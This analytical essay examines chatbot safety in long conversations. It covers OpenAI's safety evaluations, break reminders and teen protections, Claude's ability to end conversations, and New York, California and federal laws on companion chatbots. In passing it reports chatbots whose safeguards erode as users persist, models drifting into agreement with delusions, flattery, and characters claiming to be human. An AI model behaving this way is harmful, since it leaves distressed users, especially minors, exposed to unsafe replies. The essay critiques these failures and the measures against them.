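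OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several layers of protection. Training teaches the models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to direct people to a crisis line. Classifiers block some of the replies that training failed to prevent. OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a text was and let it through, and that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

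"Degrade" is imprecise, since the model's weights stay the same. The training must have less influence on replies to some long contexts than to short ones. OpenAI did not explain why, but the experiments described above suggest several possible reasons, including a user's persistence and the model's own earlier concessions.

Microsoft had at least said that it saw trouble with Bing at 15 questions. OpenAI gave neither a number of turns nor a failure rate, so outsiders had no basis for deciding where to cap ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also wanted ChatGPT to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. Frequent resets would have made this harder.

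### Reminders to take a break

OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the statement, so they were not a response to the reports of the lawsuit. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a pop-up that appears during long sessions with the question "is this a good time for a break?" The user can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI did not specify how long a session had to last before the pop-up appeared, and said it would keep adjusting the timing.

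Nothing in the announcement suggests that the model reads the pop-up, and a user who reopens the conversation after an hour's break brings back its whole history. If the accumulated text has weakened the safeguards, a break alone won't restore them.

A pause may still help the person. In its later statement, OpenAI described someone who has not slept for two nights and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. That user needs sleep more than a better reply, but a pop-up is unlikely to persuade someone who feels invincible to take a break.

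OpenAI's announcements don't report how often people take the suggested break, whether they return within minutes, or whether they are any better off. Ding and colleagues and Leins and colleagues tested reminders sent to the model, so their results can't be applied to a notice on the user's screen. OpenAI could test its reminders by withholding them from a random group of users and comparing how long the two groups chatted. It would also have to ask both groups how they were doing some weeks later, since a shorter session might only mean the user had moved to another chatbot.

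### Set hours and a version for teenagers

OpenAI added firmer limits for teenagers. Its August 2025 statement promised parental controls, and a year later the company combined these with its other measures for young users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if it estimates that they are under 18. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, the estimate is based on how a person uses the service, and adults mistaken for minors can leave the teen version by verifying their age.

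| Measure | What it does | Does it stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Suggests a pause after long use | No |
| Quiet Hours | Makes ChatGPT unavailable at chosen times | Yes, until the period ends |
| Study Hours | Turns on a mode that guides students through problems step by step | No |
| Parent notifications | Alert a parent with a linked account in some high-risk situations | No |
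| Stricter rules for replies | Rule out romantic language and claims to have feelings | No |

The teen reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). At one turn a minute, that is 90 turns. Lu and colleagues measured substantial drift in emotional conversations of at most 15 turns, so the reminder comes too late to prevent such drift. It could still discourage a habit of chatting for hours. But a teenager who chatted for 80 minutes, stopped for 100 and repeated this through a 15-hour day would use ChatGPT for six hours and 40 minutes without seeing a reminder.

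Quiet Hours are the closest thing ChatGPT has to a hard limit. Teenagers can set them for themselves, and parents can set them for a linked account. They restrict the time of day, not the length of a conversation, and the announcement doesn't mention clearing the history, so a conversation that stops at ten in the evening can presumably resume the next morning. The limit is also tied to an account, so a parent's settings would presumably not apply to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, a group OpenAI mentioned in its August 2025 statement.

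Character.AI had concluded that open-ended chat might harm minors even with perfect filters. OpenAI took the opposite view in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), which compared keeping teenagers from AI to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. OpenAI added that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That figure supports giving them access, but a teenager who asks for help with algebra may also talk to ChatGPT about loneliness.

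According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also included rules for users under 18 in the training of this model, its flagship from September 2026. With the protections for minors switched on, the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of a test for teenage users, including self-harm and emotional reliance. The training helps only when the user is known or predicted to be a minor, so a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the adult rules.

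Robbie Torney and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky, who had both commented on Character.AI, thought a separate experience for minors was the right direction. But they wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, "Now we need evidence that they work." OpenAI's test scores provide some of that evidence because they cover the model's replies, but they can't show whether Quiet Hours help a teenager sleep or whether parents use them.

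### Tests of newer models in long conversations

OpenAI published its first figure on long conversations in October 2025, after updating GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in these. It also reported that the updated model remained more reliable over long conversations where users asked for self-harm or suicide instructions.

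The text does not specify how many turns make a conversation long, or whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. If one reply in 20 fails, a person who exchanges 100 messages with the model can expect several failures, whereas most people would never see one if the rate is one conversation in 20.

Psychiatrists and psychologists from a network OpenAI had assembled reviewed more than 1,800 individual replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable in 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI does not mention clinicians checking the 95% figure.

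OpenAI used language models to grade its standard tests. The share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27% with the August version of GPT-5 to 93% with the October version, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Such a large difference is unlikely to be an artefact of the grading, but smaller differences are less reliable. On messages expressing an intent to self-harm, the October addendum reported 87% for the August version and 93% for the October version. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 89% for both. OpenAI had warned that its measurements would change over time.

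According to the November document, these tests are typically very long conversations that include bad replies from past models, and the new model has to write the next reply. A high score therefore shows that a model can recover a conversation that has already gone wrong. That is useful for someone who continues an old conversation after an update, but it doesn't show whether the new model would have made the same mistakes on its own.

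GPT-5.1 Instant, released that month, scored slightly lower than the October version of GPT-5, with 88% against 94% on mental health and 95% against 99% on emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot). Early measurements on real users suggested, with low confidence, that it did slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance. Later training can undo some of what earlier training achieved, so a company that relies on training instead of a cap has to repeat its tests with every new model.

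OpenAI later added a test closer to the original problem. A simulated user has a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies, and a grader assesses every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that did not break the company's safety policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
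| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

On self-harm, all the later models did better than GPT-5.1 Instant, and GPT-5.2 Instant scored best, ahead of both its successors. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant. It also reported no increase in undesirable replies in tests with real users, and planned to investigate why those results differed from its other tests. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users should see fewer failures than the table suggests.

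An average over replies also hides how failures are distributed across conversations. If each simulated conversation had 20 replies, a score of 91.3% would mean an average of 1.7 unsafe replies per conversation. Every reply could be unsafe in about 9% of conversations, or almost every conversation could contain one or two unsafe replies. The average also doesn't show whether failures became more common as conversations got longer, the problem OpenAI had described in August 2025. OpenAI could show this by publishing the same scores for each turn.

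In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published ten days after the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI discussed conversations in which an innocent-looking request becomes alarming in light of earlier messages. OpenAI claims that an update improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% for harm to others, but it did not publish the rates before and after the update.

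The first figure still limits how high the starting rate could have been. A rate can rise by half only if it starts at two-thirds or lower, and if OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it started at half or lower. At least a third of responses in this test must therefore have fallen short before the update, months after OpenAI had estimated over 95% reliability on other long conversations. The two results are compatible, because recognising a hidden risk is harder than refusing an open request, but they show how much a claim about long conversations depends on which conversations the tester chooses.

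In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations on all three subjects in the table. There is fairly strong evidence that newer models perform better than those of August 2025, since the early gains were large and appeared in several kinds of test. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and chose what to publish. An outside firm, Gray Swan, helped test Astra against attacks hidden in material the model reads, but OpenAI describes no outside check of the long conversations about mental health.

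The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's scores measure only whether a reply broke the company's policies, not whether it helped or harmed the user. A reply that gives a hotline number and changes the subject could pass even if it left the person feeling dismissed. The clinicians' ratings come closer to measuring this, but the clinicians also judged only the replies and did not follow what happened to users.

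OpenAI's other response was to send some sensitive conversations to a different model that it considered safer. The user continues in the same conversation, but the other model writes the next reply.

### Conversations that Claude can end

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that Claude can end a conversation in the company's consumer chat products when a user persists with harmful requests or abuse, but only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Claude can also end a conversation when a user explicitly asks. Anthropic instructed Claude not to use the ability when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

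Once Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it but can start a new one immediately. Other conversations on the account stay open. The user can also edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there, which Anthropic allowed so that people would not lose long conversations that mattered to them. The model then rereads everything up to the edited message, so the ending removes much less context than Bing's five-turn cap did.

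Anthropic developed the feature mainly because of the model's possible welfare. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but wanted to find precautions with little downside "in case such welfare is possible". In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, such as requests for sexual content involving minors. It also showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. These patterns in the model's behaviour and self-reports don't establish that it feels anything, and Anthropic's case for the feature doesn't depend on showing that it does.

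If ending a conversation is meant to protect the model, letting users restart immediately weakens that protection. An abusive user can open another chat and continue, and a fresh context gives Claude no reason to refuse sooner. The feature helps to the extent that it discourages people or interrupts an escalation. Anthropic expected that most users would never notice it. When a reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, the model "just kept chatting". One attempt can't show how often the feature works, but the result fits Anthropic's description of it as a last resort.

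Anthropic also saw the feature as having some relevance to safety. It can stop a user from pressing the model until it gives in, which is how the small models in Salmani and Lewis's experiments came to give unsafe replies. But it is meant for conversations in which Claude has refused several times and is still refusing. A model that gradually starts to comply, or to agree with a user's delusion, no longer detects a reason to end the conversation. The conversations that worried OpenAI would mostly involve this gradual change.

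Bing Chat had also ended conversations, apparently for a different reason. After the embarrassing transcripts of February 2023, it could end one over a polite question about the name Sydney. Microsoft's restriction kept the product from talking about itself in public. Under Anthropic's instructions, Claude ends conversations because of the user's conduct and can discuss highly controversial subjects. Anthropic also published its conditions and asked users to report endings that surprised them, whereas Microsoft did not explain its rule.

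### Stopping a conversation with someone in distress

Anthropic's exception for people at risk reflects a general objection to hard stops. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A turn cap would cut some of them off just after they had disclosed this. They might feel rejected, and they would lose a chatbot that could encourage them and give them a hotline number when they most needed it. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a frightened user with delusions, ChatGPT writes "Let's keep talking" after offering ways to calm down and get help.

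However, continuing the conversation can also do harm, as in OpenAI's example of the forgotten hotline. If the model has begun to give dangerous answers, each further turn may produce another. Ending the conversation would remove that danger, but not the danger the person was already in. Whether stopping is riskier than continuing depends on how the model would have replied and what the person does instead. OpenAI's tests provide some evidence about the model's replies, but none about whether someone who loses the chat calls a friend, goes to sleep or sits alone.

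Quiet Hours have the same problem. They may protect a teenager from a harmful conversation at two in the morning, or they may take away the only thing the teenager was willing to talk to. OpenAI's announcement mentions no exception for a crisis.

Connecting the user with another person avoids part of the dilemma, because the user still has someone to talk to even if the chatbot refuses to discuss the subject further. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering one-click messages to friends or family and a network of therapists that users could reach through ChatGPT. By May 2026 it described connecting people with someone they trust as one of the ways ChatGPT responds.

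Any such measure, including Claude's exception, depends on recognising who is at risk. OpenAI notes that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. This favours mild responses to a warning sign, such as showing a hotline number, which does very little harm if the user doesn't need it. Stopping the conversation on a false alarm may end one that was helping.

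## Laws that require reminders and restrictions

OpenAI chose the 90-minute interval for its teen reminder and can change it at any time, but New York and California legally require periodic notices from companies that offer companion chatbots there. New York's requirement took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both states have since passed stricter laws for minors.

These laws impose two kinds of duty. Interface duties apply to the product around the model and may require a timed notice, an age check or the removal of a feature. Output duties apply to what the model writes and may, for example, ban it from claiming to have emotions. A company can usually meet an interface duty by changing its software once, but it has to meet an output duty in every reply.

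| Law | In force | Main interface duties | Main output duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Notice every three hours for known minors | Prevent suicide content; no sexual images for minors |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Age checks | Twelve "unsafe" features barred for minors |
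| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Time limits for minors, memory off by default | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct |
| Federal GUARD Act | Not passed | No companion chatbots for minors, age checks | No posing as a licensed professional |

### Timed notices and time limits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's Article 47 applies to adults too. Its notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, according to The Indian Express, but need not suggest a break.

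The Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards* describes New York's notices as a way to "interrupt extended use". This overstates their effect, since the user can read the notice and carry on. The notices appear every three hours, twice the interval of OpenAI's teen reminder, which already comes too late to prevent drift in emotional conversations.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules that called for a pop-up after two hours of continuous use, an hour sooner than in the two American states. The pop-up would suggest that the user pause, but not require it.

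California moved from requiring reminders to requiring limits with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. According to the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a companion chatbot that allows minors to use it must by default limit minors to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day. It must also turn off push notifications and "persistent conversational memory", meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

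The time limits are firm, but a child can easily get around them. The law does not set how long a break must last before a new session begins, so a child might stop for a minute and start another hour. The daily limit covers all the chatbots one company runs, so the child could spend two more hours with a competitor's. An hour also allows about 60 turns. The limits are therefore better suited to curbing habitual use than to preventing a chatbot from misbehaving during a conversation.

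Under SB 1119, a company must have "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its child safety measures before it turns on memory by default for users aged 16 or 17. The law lists "limits on multiturn conversations" as one possible control. This is the closest provision in any of these statutes to Microsoft's turn cap, but it is optional and does not specify a number of turns.

For those older teenagers, saved conversations that the user can choose to continue don't count as persistent memory, provided the company doesn't build a lasting profile from them. The law makes no such exception for children under 16. If reopening an earlier chat counts as persistent memory for them, the default setting in effect requires a full reset after each conversation. A court or the attorney general may read the law less strictly.

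California's new law, SB 1119, deletes the special duties towards minors in the old one, SB 243, including the three-hour reminder. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of its requirements only begin on 1 July. On the face of the text, it seems California will require no periodic reminder for minors during those six months. The duties that protect all users, including the suicide protocol, remain.

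In California, a company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections for children. Adults would then also have the two-hour daily limit until the company had actual knowledge that they were adults. Few companies that depend on heavy users are likely to choose this.

### The proposed federal ban

The GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots nationwide in the United States. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026.

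The amendment removed a requirement to remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human, keeping only a disclosure at the start of each conversation. It also narrowed the age checks from AI chatbots in general to companion chatbots. The bill sets criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offence for companies whose products have sexually explicit conversations with children or push them towards self-harm.

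The committee formally reported the amended text to the Senate on 11 May (U.S. Congress, 2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. In June the House version was still waiting for a committee to consider it, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a rival bill based on family accounts that parents manage. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes four more rival proposals on children's safety, some of them covering chatbots, that a Senate committee approved in August.

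Unless both chambers pass the GUARD Act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The unanimous committee vote suggests that the proposal could keep its support under a new majority.

### Claims of emotion, opinions and flattery

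New York's Article 48, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, mainly regulates what chatbots output. Its definition of a "covered AI companion" in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) includes any generative AI system that people address in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

A company may not let a minor use a chatbot that suggests at any point that it is human, is alive or feels human emotions. The chatbot also can't claim a personal or professional relationship with the minor, present opinions as its own, flatter the minor, or ask unprompted questions about the minor's feelings. Further bans cover sexual content, encouraging self-harm or drug use, and urging the minor to keep the conversations secret.

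A company can meet a few of these duties partly by removing a feature. Switching off invented characters for minors would prevent many claims to be human, because a character's description often requires the chatbot to make such claims. But a teenager can still ask a general assistant to play a boyfriend, and the assistant can express emotion, as in "I'm so happy for you", without playing a character.

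Flattery is harder to restrict because no feature produces it. A filter that looks for words of praise can't tell whether "Excellent answer" is useful feedback or flattery unless it also checks the pupil's algebra. California's law accounts for this by prohibiting praise that is "disproportionate to the context", but a person or software still has to judge whether the praise is disproportionate.

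A cap on turns doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can flatter someone in its first reply. Suppose 100,000 minors in New York each exchange 20 turns a day with a chatbot, and one reply in a thousand breaks a rule, no matter how early or late it comes in the conversation. That makes 2,000 unlawful replies a day, with or without a cap.

To reduce the rate of bad replies itself, a company has to change the model's weights, the system prompt or the filters on its replies. None of these changes brings the rate to exactly zero, because the model picks each word by probability. California requires "reasonable measures to prevent" the prohibited conduct, so a company that trained and tested its model carefully has a defence if a bad reply still gets through. New York instead bans the feature outright, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

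Article 48 doesn't specify whether violations are counted per reply, per user or per feature. If they were counted per reply, the penalties in the example could reach $50 million a day. Courts are unlikely to impose penalties that large over occasional compliments, but the uncertainty gives companies a reason to block minors instead of trying to comply.

### Forgetting personal matters after twelve hours

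Article 48 also forbids a chatbot from using what a minor told it about their health, well-being or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. The ban affects the model's input more than its wording. In the context formula given at the start, it removes the personal part of the remembered material and, in sessions longer than 12 hours, of the older messages.

The result is a partial reset. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she is depressed, has quarrelled with her mother and is learning about quadratic equations. On Tuesday the chatbot may use the fact that she is learning about equations, but not the depression or the quarrel. A company could try to sort every stored fact, although "matters personal to the user" could cover nearly anything. It would be simpler to switch memory off for minors, start each session with a fresh context and end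 any session after 12 hours. This is the only item on New York's list that a company can fully satisfy by changing settings.

The ban could also help reduce flattery, since Jain and colleagues linked stored profiles to undue agreement in some models. But the chatbot can still respond to anything the teenager repeats after the reset, including the depression if she mentions it again on Tuesday.

A more worrying problem is that the reset can erase a warning sign, such as a message about wanting to die. OpenAI's safety summaries carry such signs into later conversations, but New York's ban has no safety exception. California's rule is better because its definition of persistent memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". New York's attorney general can issue regulations under Article 48, which could perhaps clarify the point, since Article 47 already requires companion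 chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts.

### Objections to the laws and the case for them

Business groups called New York's law unconstitutionally vague and too broad as soon as Hochul signed it (Atkins, 2026, *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, also said several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

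Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta, also argues that the vague language may violate the First Amendment. Rules about a chatbot's output are probably more vulnerable to this argument than time limits, because they target what the chatbot expresses, including opinions. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech, and Judge Conway left the question open in the Garcia case.

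Stieber (2026) reports in *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* that the group also objects that companies may cut minors off from tutoring, homework help, coding assistants and career platforms. The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, made much the same prediction about an earlier draft in its memo *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026). Article 48 exempts tools for research or technical assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A general assistant that helps with chemistry doesn't qualify, because it can also talk about a break-up.

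The law doesn't ban tutoring, and a chatbot could still explain photosynthesis without claiming to be a friend. On a plain reading, though, some teaching would be at risk. A history class couldn't interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln, because the chatbot would be suggesting that it was a human character. If a pupil asked the chatbot which of two opening paragraphs it preferred, it could say that the second states the argument sooner, but not "I like the second one".

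Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans have already proved ineffective on social media. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. She also warns of a patchwork of state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states this year.

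Privacy groups worry more about the age checks. Before senators narrowed the GUARD Act, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned on its campaign page *Tell Congress* that the bill would make people hand over identity documents or biometric data before they could ask a chatbot a question. New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to offer at least one method that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data right after the check.

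Supporters reply that companies already had the chance to act voluntarily. At the signing in California, Maria Raine, Adam's mother, said that companies had released these chatbots to children "with vastly inadequate protections" and that many parents hadn't understood the dangers (L.A. Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, reported that more than 300 mental health practitioners in New York had endorsed Article 48.

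Another argument supports output duties in particular. Dona Fraser of BBB National Programs, which runs industry self-regulation schemes, said it isn't enough to add guardrails "for something that happens after the fact". In Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors*, she called for companies to understand the risks first and build their products accordingly. In ParentsTogether Action's test, Character.AI's disclaimer did not stop its characters from claiming to be real, which supports her view.

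The supporters have the better argument about where the problem lies, but the critics are more convincing about the wording of New York's law. Requiring reasonable measures, as California does, would still regulate the model's replies without making every compliment a possible offence. OpenAI publicly supported the Californian law, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded when AFP asked about New York's, according to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*.

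### Enforcement, and evidence that a chatbot has changed

No public enforcement action under SB 243 or Article 47 seems to have been reported yet. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because their first reports under SB 243 aren't due until July 2027 and regulators can't easily check whether a notice appeared on a teenager's phone. Meanwhile, states have relied on older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

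The remedies will soon be stronger. California's SB 1119 lets prosecutors seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and families can sue over actual harm. In New York, only the attorney general can sue under Article 48, but a court could order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Such an order could include the model's weights, though it would be based on how the company got the data, not on how the model behaved.

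None of the laws requires a company to prove that it has corrected the behaviour that led to a limit. SB 243 requires companies to report how many crisis referrals a chatbot issued, but that number can rise because the detector improved or because more users were in distress. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but these measure users' state of mind rather than the chatbot's behaviour. Article 48 prohibits certain replies but does not require tests of how often they occur.

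SB 1119 requires a company to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified chatbot before releasing it to minors, summarise the results of its evaluations, and document what it did about the risks. By 2029, an independent auditor must also describe how those remedies were tested. But a remedy can be a filter or a time limit, so a company could satisfy the auditor without changing the model's weights. The law doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require a comparison with the earlier version.

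It also has two large exemptions. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit until 2032, an exemption that would almost certainly have covered Character.AI. And a company that bars minors doesn't have to assess the risks to them. It only has to publish a description of how it checks ages, even though any minors who get past those checks will be using a chatbot that nobody has assessed for children.

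California nearly adopted a much stricter test. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. No company could have passed this test if it were taken literally, because no number of clean test conversations rules out every failure. A workable version would set a maximum failure rate and a way to measure it.

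The missing evidence matters most when a limit is voluntary, because a company can end its own limit once it decides the problem is solved, while a time limit required by law stays in place whether or not the model improves. Luka restored Replika's erotic role-play by offering customers the old version, and Meta alone will decide when its characters are ready for teenagers again. From July 2027, a relaunch for minors in California will require a risk assessment, but parents will see only a general description of the company's safeguards and, if the company is large enough to need an audit, a high-level summary of the auditor's report.
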